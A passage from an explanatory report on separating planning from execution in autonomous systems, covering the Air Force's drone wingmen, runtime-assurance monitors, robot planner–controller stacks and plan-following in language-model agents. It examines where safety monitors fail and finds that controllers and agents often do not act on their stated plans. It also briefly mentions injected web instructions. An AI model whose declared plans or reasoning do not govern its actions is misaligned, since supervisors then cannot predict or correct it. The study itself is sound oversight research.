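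The flights showed that mission software from one company can direct another company's aircraft through A-GRA, and that an aircraft can change its mission software in the air. Helfrich said Sidekick and Hivemind had both performed as expected. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) claimed success on every test point required to show full integration. These are judgements by the suppliers and their customer. The tasks were also basic. Jensen compared the software to a student pilot who must first stay inside the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft.

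The tests showed that two pairings of mission software and aircraft work, but not that the software can be swapped between the aircraft. Each contracted supplier had flown on only the CCA assigned to it and could have adjusted its software to that aircraft. Bradley said that Hivemind flew General Atomics' CCA in simulation and that the Air Force had paired his company with Anduril for real flights. The Air Force claimed more in its release, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, which presents the tests as showing that mission software can be decoupled from a particular vehicle.

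The mid-air switch is better evidence, although Anduril made both the aircraft and the replacement software and so knew both sides of the interface. Hivemind had also flown on several other aircraft, including General Atomics' older MQ-20 and a helicopter. Northrop Grumman later made a similar switch on its Talon IQ test aircraft, from Hivemind back to its own software.

### The April crash

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued that day, announced that the company was pausing flight tests and would not speculate about the cause.

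On 21 May 2026, General Atomics reported in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* that a safety review had traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company's president, David Alexander, said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for this prototype.

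An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to predict how the aircraft will respond. A heavier aircraft needs more lift to climb at the same rate. The centre of gravity affects how readily the nose rises or falls when the control surfaces move, and if it is too far back the aircraft can become unstable. Both change as the aircraft burns fuel or releases weapons. The company's wording doesn't make clear whether the autopilot had the wrong figures or used the right ones incorrectly. Either error is especially dangerous just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and has little height in which to recover.

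Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* points out that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy and separate from the mission software. So by the manufacturer's account, the execution component failed. The company's announcement does not mention whether Sidekick was running on that flight. If it was, it could have issued a sensible command that the autopilot carried out badly.

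General Atomics changed the autopilot software before flights resumed, and what it calls "technical authorities" approved the change. The announcement does not describe the change. Test flights restarted on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, a company spokesman said in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026).

The Air Force took part in the review and cleared the aircraft to fly, so it evidently accepts the explanation. Helfrich said the programme had "identified a risk" and "learned from the data". Still, the published explanation comes from the manufacturer, and outsiders can't check it against a timeline like the one investigators released after the Tempe crash.

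The crash showed that the YFQ-42A's flight software was not settled, which weakens one argument for the separation. Before the crash, Air & Space Forces Magazine had written that Collins and Shield AI could update their software without worrying about the aircraft's safety, because the flight software was already settled. Repairing the flight software can also change how the aircraft responds to commands, so a mission package tested on the old version may need new tests. Still, the separation presumably simplified the repair, because General Atomics could change its autopilot without altering Collins's code.

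Helfrich also said that having several suppliers kept the programme moving, since Air Force crews flew Anduril's YFQ-44A in the same week that General Atomics stopped flying. That benefit came from having a second aircraft, because changing the mission software on a YFQ-42A would not have replaced its autopilot.

### From production contracts to a missile launch

In mid-June the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. It bought the mission software separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that may compete to supply it over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. All must keep complying with A-GRA. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month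 contests, after which the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, a condition that is easier to enforce when it can switch to another company's software.

In June the Air Force spoke of a fleet of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September the target was at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

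In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight by sending it broad instructions, which its onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The test, described in ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, used one uncrewed jet, so it did not cover the harder job of managing several. A third type, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, had made its first fully autonomous flight by 6 October, when Stassis (2026), *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, was published.

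By 1 December, a YFQ-42A flying over the Mojave Desert had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Dividing the software in two does not settle what the flight software should do when the mission software orders something dangerous. It could simply obey. *Runtime assurance* instead pairs a runtime monitor, like the validation layer in Waymo's cars, with a simple controller that can take over. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has four elements:

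- A complex controller does the job well, but nobody can verify it fully. It might be a neural network.
- A simple controller does less, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe. For an aircraft, it might only level the wings and climb.
- A runtime monitor reads the state of the system, such as height, speed and attitude.
- A switching rule determines when the simple controller takes over and when it gives control back.

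A state is recoverable if the simple controller can take over in that state and keep the aircraft safe. The monitor allows a command only if the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state when the monitor can next intervene. So if the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, the simple controller can always take over and keep it safe.

This argument holds for any complex controller, even one that is badly trained or hostile, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. That would give the Air Force much of what it wants from separate mission software. But the flight software needs a monitor of this kind and the authority to overrule the mission software, and a common message format doesn't provide either.

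Designers also need to choose carefully when the simple controller returns control. If it does so as soon as the aircraft is safe, the complex controller may repeat the same dive, and the two will keep taking over from each other. Designers can require a larger safety margin to return control than to take it, or leave the simple controller in charge until a person hands control back.

### How early the switch must come

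Suppose an aircraft must not go below a certain height, its floor. It is descending at 100 metres per second, and the simple controller needs 300 metres to stop the descent. The monitor takes half a second to detect the danger and switch, during which the aircraft falls another 50 metres:

margin = descent speed × detection time + recovery height = 100 × 0.5 + 300 = 350 metres

The monitor must therefore act at least 350 metres above the floor. If it acts at 340 metres, the aircraft drops 10 metres below the floor, even though the detector and the simple controller both worked as specified.

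The recovery height isn't a constant. If the simple controller slows the descent at a steady rate *a*, an aircraft with descent speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* metres. A recovery of 300 metres from 100 metres per second implies a rate of about 16.7 metres per second squared, which gives these margins at higher speeds:

| Descent speed (m/s) | Fall during detection (m) | Recovery height (m) | Margin (m) |
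|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| 150 | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| 200 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |

A descent that is 50% faster needs more than twice the margin. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 350 metres would be useless in a steep dive, so it has to recalculate the threshold continually. It must also allow for the complex controller steepening the dive during the half-second before the switch.

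### Where the guarantee stops

The fallback's safety proof assumes that the monitor knows the aircraft's true state. Engineers sometimes mistakenly conclude that a verified fallback makes the whole system safe. If the aircraft is descending at 110 metres per second but its instruments show 100, the fallback needs 418 metres to stop the descent. Switching to the fallback 350 metres above the floor then takes the aircraft 68 metres below it.

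An error in the weight estimate can also make the aircraft break through the floor. If the aircraft is 10% heavier than its software assumes, and the wings can produce only the lift assumed in the original calculation, recovery from 100 metres per second takes about 351 metres instead of 300, and the aircraft ends up about 50 metres below the floor. Weight is one of the two quantities that General Atomics says its autopilot miscalculated. If the autopilot, the monitor and the fallback all use the same weight estimate, one error can make all three fail, so the monitor needs to be independent of the sources of error as well as of the mission software.

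The fallback must also work from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. A pull-up that engineers have verified from a wings-level descent may fail when the aircraft is upside down, stalled or damaged. Near the runway, there may be no state from which the aircraft can recover. An aircraft that has just taken off can't keep 350 metres of spare height, so the floor has to be lower or absent there, and the guarantee no longer holds. This kind of fallback might not have helped the YFQ-42A in April.

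A cautious monitor will sometimes raise false alarms. If it checks ten times a second, it makes 144,000 checks in a four-hour flight. Even if only one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the fallback will take over needlessly about 1.4 times per flight. Each time, the aircraft abandons its task and flies a predictable manoeuvre, which could be fatal in combat. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for poor instruments, but then the aircraft can't fly low enough for hills to hide it from radar. A switching rule can use an estimated probability of harm instead of a distance, as the Scientist AI proposal does, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

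The U.S. Air Force has tried layered protection on a jet flown by AI. Its *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* quotes Colonel Tucker Hamilton as saying that the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework", but one flight can't establish how often such a framework would fail.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which overrides human pilots to prevent crashes, has a much longer record. The Air Force has been fitting it to F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the jet would take in an automatic pull-up and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g. Its designers put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, so it waits until almost the last moment to act.

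In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. Footage the Air Force later declassified shows the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system taking over at a little under 9,000 feet and the jet levelling out at a little over 4,000. By 2019 the system's developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. That count covers only successes, so it doesn't show what share of dangerous dives the system catches. Its task was also easier because the ground doesn't move and the Air Force has good maps of it.

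A monitor can enforce only rules that its designers can express in terms of what it measures. Height above the ground is easy to measure, but it may be hard to determine whether a radar contact is hostile. An aircraft could therefore stay within every flight limit while its mission software chose the wrong target, and taking control of the aircraft after it had launched a missile would not bring the missile back.

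## Robots in which a planning model instructs a control model

In the Air Force's uncrewed jets, mission software sends commands to flight software in a standard message format. In many recent robots, the decision component instead sends the execution component short sentences. The decision component, or planner, is a vision-language model that takes camera images and writes an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl". The execution component, or controller, is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the robot's arms and grippers. Developers usually make one by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots that people steered by hand.

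Google DeepMind's robots use a planning model to instruct a control model. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, the planner sends the controller a natural-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). Parada (2026), the company's head of robotics, announced a successor in November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), humanoid robots running the new version worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, with a reported success rate of 96%.

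*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar et al., Google DeepMind, June 2026) gives two reasons for adding a planner. Vision-language-action models learn mostly from short recordings, so they do poorly on tasks with several steps. Training on movements also damages the reasoning ability of the original vision-language model, while a separate planner retains that ability.

### The control loop

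Hu and colleagues describe two-level robots in terms of *options*, a concept from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined options as ways of acting over a period of time while responding to what happens. An option has three parts: the situations in which it may start, a rule for choosing movements, and a termination condition. For example, "put the banana in the bowl" can start when the banana is within reach and ends when the banana is in the bowl.

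The robot repeats this loop:

1. It takes camera images. Software may add a text description, such as which objects are touching.
2. A memory module adds some of the earlier observations and commands.
3. The planner receives the overall task and all this material, and writes one command. Its prompt asks for something the robot can do within ten seconds.
4. The controller produces movements from the latest images and the command. It does so repeatedly, with new images each time but the same command.
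5. When the termination condition holds, control returns to the planner.

Let *I* be the overall task, *m* the material from memory, *l* a command, and *o* the latest images. The probability that the robot makes movement *a* is then

P(a | m, o, I) = Σ P_controller(a | o, l) × P_planner(l | m, I)

where the sum runs over every command the planner might write. Suppose the planner writes "pick up the banana" with probability 0.9 and "pick up the pen" with probability 0.1. If the controller reaches for the banana 80% of the time after the banana command and 30% of the time after the pen command, the robot reaches for the banana with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

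The task appears only in the planner's term, so it can affect the movement only through the command. If the controller reaches for the banana 80% of the time regardless of the command, the sum is 0.8 for any planner, and the planner's commands have no effect on the result.

Unlike an option, a command in this loop has no rule for when it may start, so the planner has to infer from its images and memory whether the command is feasible. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a planner that checks feasibility by estimating each step's chance of success, which it learns to do from both failed and successful demonstrations. It discards unpromising sequences before the robot moves. To save time, it searches through possible sequences only once, at the start, so its estimates can become outdated as the robot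 works.

### What the planner adds

Hu and colleagues ran their main experiments in a simulation of ALOHA, a two-armed table-top robot. They used five tasks in each of three categories and ran 200 trials of each task, each limited to two minutes. Short tasks involved moving one object. Long tasks involved two or three such moves, such as putting the banana in the bowl and the mug on the plate. Reasoning tasks described objects indirectly, as in "put the sourest fruit in the bowl".

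One experiment compared three systems with the same controller. The first had no planner, so the controller received the whole task as its instruction. The second, a naive hierarchy, had a planner that answered without reasoning first, saw only raw images, had no memory, and took back control at fixed intervals. The third, the best hierarchy, combined the settings that had done best in separate tests: a planner that reasoned before answering, descriptions of which objects were touching, notes from earlier runs, and a program that detected whether the robot had completed each command.

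| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Fruits placed by a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

Four of the five long tasks needed two moves, so squaring the success rate on short tasks gives a rough prediction for long ones. For the system without a planner, this predicts 48%, but it succeeded only 25% of the time. Errors accumulating over two moves therefore explain only part of its failures on long tasks. The same calculation predicts 61% for the best hierarchy, which reached 67%, probably because its planner could order a failed move again. In one run on the real robot, the system recovered after misplacing a fruit and finished the task.

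The best simulated system had information that a real robot would lack. Its scene descriptions and success detector both used simulator data on which objects were touching. The system also had notes from ten earlier runs of the same task. For the real robot, the researchers replaced the contact data with object positions in the camera image and used a success detector that didn't rely on simulator data. Each system had five trials with three fruits. Chance could easily explain the difference between 12 fruits and 9, but the difference between 12 and 3 is much harder to explain that way.

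The contact data helped because the planner often misjudged the scene. On long tasks in a standard set-up, the robot succeeded 38.8% of the time when the planner had only images, 47.9% when it also had a description based on object positions, and 52.4% when the description used contact data. A description written from the images alone did not help.

### Planner size and controller responsiveness

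Using a larger planning model made little difference. Hu and colleagues tried three sizes of Google's Gemini 2.5, all with reasoning switched on. On long tasks, the smallest model succeeded 58.2% of the time, the middle one 52.4% and the largest 53.1%. Switching reasoning off made more difference, lowering the smallest model's success rate to 48.7%. The researchers suggest that a small model knows enough to plan how to move objects around a table, and that a larger one might help with something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine.

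These differences are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two success rates on long tasks, 52.4% and 58.2%, for what appears to be the same set-up with the middle-sized model. If the higher figure is right, that model ties with the smallest, which still shows no advantage from size.

The controller mattered far more than the planner's size. The team repeated its tests with other models on a simulated benchmark called LIBERO, using Qwen3-VL as the planner and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, as the controller. Planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% of the time, and these differences were within the margin of error. The researchers then trained the controller further on a single instruction, which made it less responsive to other instructions, and success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%.

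Further training also reduced success on the simulated ALOHA robot, even though the extra demonstrations came from the same simulator as the tests. Success fell from 63.4% to 54.6% on short tasks and from 41.3% to 7.5% on long tasks. At a 54.6% success rate, a robot would complete two independent short tasks in a row about 30% of the time, so weaker individual moves can't account for most of the drop on long tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute that drop to poorer instruction following. A controller trained on a narrow set of instructions can fail when the wording changes slightly, and a planner may word the same command differently each time.

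UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that, according to Parada, developers of factory robots must choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do many tasks. A robot that fills the same trays all day may lose little from narrow training. But if a part is dropped and the planner has to respond with an unusual command, a narrowly trained controller could be unable to carry it out.

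A highly skilled controller still needs a good planner, because its skill is useless if the commands don't trigger it. Hu and colleagues wrote a controller that used simulator data to move almost perfectly when it could find a known verb and noun in the command, and otherwise did nothing. The full hierarchy succeeded about 95% of the time on difficult long tasks. When the researchers removed the scene descriptions or the memory, or used the naive hierarchy, success dropped, in the worst case to nearly zero. A planner with no record that a command had no effect is unlikely to reword it. The scripted controller exaggerates the problem, since a learned one would usually do something in response to an unfamiliar sentence.

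Engineers can find out which part is at fault by replacing the planner's choices with ideal ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this for a two-level system that plans with numerical targets instead of sentences. The low-level part succeeded 73.3% of the time on a simulated pushing task when it received targets taken from recorded runs. The researchers concluded that the main fault was in the targets the high-level part normally chose.

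Planners can also learn what a particular controller can do. In the ALOHA simulation, giving the planner a longer history of the current run made little difference, but giving it a summary of ten earlier runs raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0%. The summary described which commands the controller could carry out, which is information the loop otherwise lacks. The uncertainty over the 52.4% figure applies here too, although success on reasoning tasks also rose, from 72.6% to 80.3%.

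### When control returns to the planner

Hu and colleagues compared three termination conditions:

| Termination condition | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The planner estimates in advance how long the command will take | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Control returns every 8 seconds | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| A detector reports that the robot has completed the command | 57.4% | 80.9% |

Estimating in advance how long each command would take worked poorly, probably because the controller takes a different amount of time on each attempt. A timer is simpler, but if the interval is too long, the robot wastes part of its two-minute trial on commands it has already completed or cannot complete. An eight-second interval allows at most 15 commands per trial. The researchers recommend intervals of 4 to 8 seconds, since shorter ones require more computation for little gain.

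A success detector can falsely report success or miss a real one. The researchers made their detector give wrong answers 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The robot performed no worse at 10%, but at the higher rates, false reports of success greatly reduced its performance because the planner went on to the next command with the banana still on the table. Missed successes did less harm because the detector soon checked again and usually got it right.

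That second result may be too optimistic. The errors in the experiment were independent of each other, but a camera that can't see the banana behind the bowl will miss it at every check. The robot would then keep repeating a finished command until its time ran out.

A controller can also make this kind of mistake without a planner. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four controllers on a cheap robot arm and used the term "state mismatch" for errors such as continuing a transfer after the gripper had failed to grasp the object. Unstable movement caused more failures than state mismatch did, so a planner with accurate feedback would have prevented only some of them.

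### Arms that wait for plans

Hu and colleagues assumed that objects stay still while the planner works and that delays don't matter much. Xie, Ma and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore measured those delays in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (September 2026). As a baseline for their experiments, they adapted π0.5 so that its planner writes *waypoints* instead of sentences, and the controller turns each waypoint into movements. A waypoint contains a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and how many control steps the movement should take.

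On a real two-armed robot, the planner took 1,094 milliseconds to write a plan. It generated the plan one symbol at a time, which could take 120 passes through a model with two billion parameters. Including the controller's own computation and data transfer, the robot waited 1,266 milliseconds for about half a second of movement, and then requested a new plan. A simple calculation gives the share of time spent moving:

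0.5 / (0.5 + 1.27) ≈ 28%

The measured share was 29%, so the arms stood waiting 71% of the time.

Xie and colleagues changed the planner to generate a whole waypoint in each pass, which cut the maximum from 120 passes to 8. A plan then took 125 milliseconds, the full request took 293 milliseconds, and the arms moved 66% of the time. Most of the remaining delay came from the controller. In 270 recorded cases where the plan should have ended, the new planner marked the end in 61%, while the old one never did.

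Faster planning did not make the real robot succeed more often. On three tasks, such as swapping two peppers between plates, the robot succeeded in 48 of 60 trials with the slow planner and 46 of 60 with the fast one. The peppers stayed where they were while the arms waited, so a delay made the task take longer but probably did little other harm.

A planning model's delay matters more when the robot's surroundings are changing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HiRT, a robot system in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast controller. The controller keeps using new images while it waits for guidance. This design raised success on tasks with changing scenes from 48% to 75%, but left success on static tasks about the same. The three-layer architectures of the 1990s had the same central idea of running fast control routines under a slow planner.

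### A controller that succeeds without its plan

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the controller used the plans it received. They defined two measures. *Sensitivity* compares two changes in movement:

sensitivity = change when the waypoint changes / change when only the random noise changes

The controller uses flow matching, which starts from random noise, so its movements vary slightly even when its other inputs are the same. A sensitivity of 100% means changing the waypoint alters the movement as much as this random variation does. The researchers kept the images, instruction and noise fixed while changing the waypoint, and took the median over 64 movements.

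*Utility* measures how much the plan contributes to success:

utility = success rate with the plan intact − success rate with its targets erased

The researchers erased a target by replacing it with the arm's current position, which made the waypoint an instruction to stay in place.

In the baseline, the controller's sensitivity to erasing the target was only 0.6%, compared with 281% for changing the main camera image, 158% for changing the instruction, and 19% for lengthening the movement by four control steps. On LIBERO's long tasks, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with the fast planner, and erasing every target left that rate unchanged, giving a utility of zero.

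The controller could learn to ignore the target because it also received the images and the instruction. It was trained to imitate demonstrations, and if the images and instruction already determine the right movement, it can imitate that movement without using the target.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, analyse a similar problem with instructions. Let *v* be the image, *l* the instruction and *a* the action. Then

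I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction still is given the image. If a scene could go with four equally likely instructions, that uncertainty is two bits, and the controller has to use the instruction to choose correctly. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", the uncertainty is zero, and the instruction gives the controller no information beyond what is in the image.

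Lian and colleagues trained one controller with instructions and another without. On the LIBERO benchmark's long tasks, where each scene has only one task, the controller trained without instructions succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the other. On another part of the benchmark, where the same scene can have several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, the rates were 9.8% and 97.4%.

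A controller can ignore its instructions even if it was trained with them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) gave a trained controller blank instructions, and its success barely changed on one group of tasks but fell considerably on long ones.

Xie and colleagues measured the zero utility on the long tasks, where a controller can usually infer the job from the scene. High success on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a controller uses its plan, because it can do well without one.

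### Making the controller use the target

To give the target more influence, Xie and colleagues first fed it directly into every layer of the controller, but success fell sharply to 15%. In the training demonstrations, the distance from the arm to the target was almost exactly the sum of the movements that the controller had to learn. The controller could therefore infer much of what it needed from the target, and it learned to rely on the target more and the camera images less. In operation, it could no longer use the images properly to correct its movements, and every failed run ran out of time.

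The successful version kept the direct connection but restricted it in three ways. The target affected only the early stage of generating a movement, which sets the movement's rough direction. During training, the researchers added random errors to the targets, so the controller had to check them against the images. They also removed the target 15% of the time.

| Connection | Sensitivity to the target | Response to images, compared with baseline | Success on long tasks | Utility |
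|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Direct, unrestricted | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Direct, restricted | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The unrestricted version had by far the highest sensitivity and the lowest success, so sensitivity alone is a poor measure of how good the connection is. The targets improved the controller's performance once it could use them properly, so the baseline controller's disregard for them can't be defended on the grounds that they were poor.

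The repaired robot still succeeded almost 89% of the time with its targets erased, so it needed them in only a small share of runs. The team trained each version only once, so some of the gain from 91.0% to 96.2% may be luck. On the real robot, the repaired version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, which is too close to the comparison results of 48 and 46 to show an improvement. The researchers ran the erasure test only in simulation, so the real trials don't show how much the controller used its plans.

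### What a person learns from reading the plan

Hu's narrowly trained controllers could not follow many of their commands, which was evident from their failed tasks. The baseline controller of Xie and colleagues succeeded without using its targets, so engineers could not detect the problem from its success rate. They had to change the plan and check whether the movement changed too.

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its robots' explanations of their thinking make their decisions "more transparent". The explanations may well be useful, but a supervisor can predict what the robot will do from its plan only if the controller uses the plan. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned from demonstrations in which a knife on the counter always goes into the drawer. For months its planner writes "put the knife in the drawer" and the robot does so, so plan adherence is perfect. One day, when somebody is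 standing by the drawer, the planner writes "leave the knife and bring the plate". A supervisor approves this, but the controller picks up the knife as usual. The earlier match between plans and actions gave the supervisor confidence in the plans, but it was not evidence that the plans affected what the robot did.

Editing the plan could fail for the same reason. In the Singapore experiment, the erased waypoints amounted to orders to stay still, but the simulated arm still finished its tasks. A person who needs to stop such a robot must be able to cut off its movements directly, because changing the plan may have no effect.

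Checking that a robot's explanation matches its action doesn't solve the problem either because, as with Alpamayo-R1, a match doesn't show that the explanation produced the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that produces the action. They test for the second kind by overwriting the reasoning. If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right. When they compared two training stages of an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes, they found that further training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

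Some controllers use only part of the text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted a robot's written reasoning before it acted. Changing the names of objects affected its actions, but changing words such as "left" or the order of the steps had little effect. Checking whether the reasoning named the right object would therefore help a supervisor predict the robot's movement, but checking the directions or the order of the steps would help much less.

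It is safer to check the movement itself, as Waymo's validation layer does. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes a method in which the robot generates several possible movements and selects one whose outcome fits the written plan. The plan then affects what the robot does even if the controller tends to disregard it. The method works only if at least one of the candidates fits the plan and the robot can predict each one's outcome.

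## Language-model agents that write a plan and then carry it out

The robots in the previous section used one model to write instructions and another to move the arms. Software agents often use a single language model to write the plan and issue the tool calls, and nothing forces the calls to follow the plan. Builders can leave out the plan, or write a program that takes the agent through the plan's steps.

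### One trip, booked two ways

The best-known step-by-step design is ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023. In each round of a ReAct agent's loop, the model reads the task and the record so far, writes some reasoning, and issues one tool call. Software runs the call and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished. A *plan-then-execute* agent instead writes the whole list of steps first, and an executor works through it.

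Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference: a flight that lands on Monday before 6 p.m., a hotel for two nights and a taxi from the airport, for at most €700 in total. A plan-then-execute agent looks up the timetable and writes this plan:

1. Book the €200 flight that lands at 4 p.m.
2. Book a hotel near the venue for up to €400.
3. Book an airport taxi for 4:45 p.m.

When the executor tries to pay, the 4 p.m. flight has sold out. The airline offers a seat at the same price on a flight that lands at 9:30 p.m., or one for €90 more on a flight that lands at 5:15. The plan is now out of date. An executor that is given only its current step, "book the €200 flight", may accept the 9:30 flight, then book the hotel and order the taxi for 4:45 as planned. Every tool call succeeds, but the taxi arrives almost five hours before the traveller.

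A ReAct agent reads the page before it chooses its next action, so it can reject the 9:30 flight, take the 5:15 one and later order the taxi for 6 p.m. But it is weak at looking ahead. It has now spent €290, and if it books a €400 hotel, it will have €10 left for the taxi. A planner that added up the cost of the whole trip would have looked for a cheaper hotel.

Builders can combine the two designs by revising the plan as results come in. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues describe a travel-booking system that does this in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. Its planner is a conventional search program that reasons about places and means of transport. A language-model agent makes each booking and learns details the planner doesn't represent, such as prices and hotel check-in times. After each booking, a monitor checks the result against the plan. If a call failed, the system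 tries it again. If the booking succeeded but conflicts with the plan or the schedule, the system updates the planner's description of the situation and makes a new plan. The 9:30 flight should trigger a new plan if the monitor notices the conflict. Daneshi and colleagues warn that agents can also make mistakes when reporting the state of the world.

Replanning gives up one advantage of a fixed plan, which is that instructions planted in a web page can't add steps to it.

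### How often agents keep to their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three conditions, using the same models and tools in each:

- **Flat ReAct:** the model acts step by step without a written plan.
- **Plan+ReAct:** the model chooses a type of plan and writes one, and a ReAct agent receives it as text. Nothing makes the agent follow it.
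- **Planning-as-Routing:** the model chooses a type of plan, and an ordinary program sends the task to an executor built for that type.

The model could choose among four planning modes. A *predefined* plan is a complete list of steps that never changes. In a *sequential* plan, the agent carries out one step and may then revise the rest. In a *hierarchical* plan, an orchestrator divides the task into subgoals and gives them to workers. In *search*, the agent writes several competing plans and carries out each from a fresh start. A language model then picks the most promising run.

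The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld has simulated household chores, Mind2Web and WebArena have tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has real bugs from open-source software. The three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest of 2026.

To find out whether Plan+ReAct agents kept to their plans, the researchers wrote rules that matched each planned step to the agent's actions. A plan counted as kept only if every step that the rules could check appeared in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed. The table gives the percentage of plans kept, overall and by number of steps:

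| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
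| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

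The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three benchmarks. That range excludes WebArena, where the rates were higher, and Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench falls below it. The full range is 12–68%.

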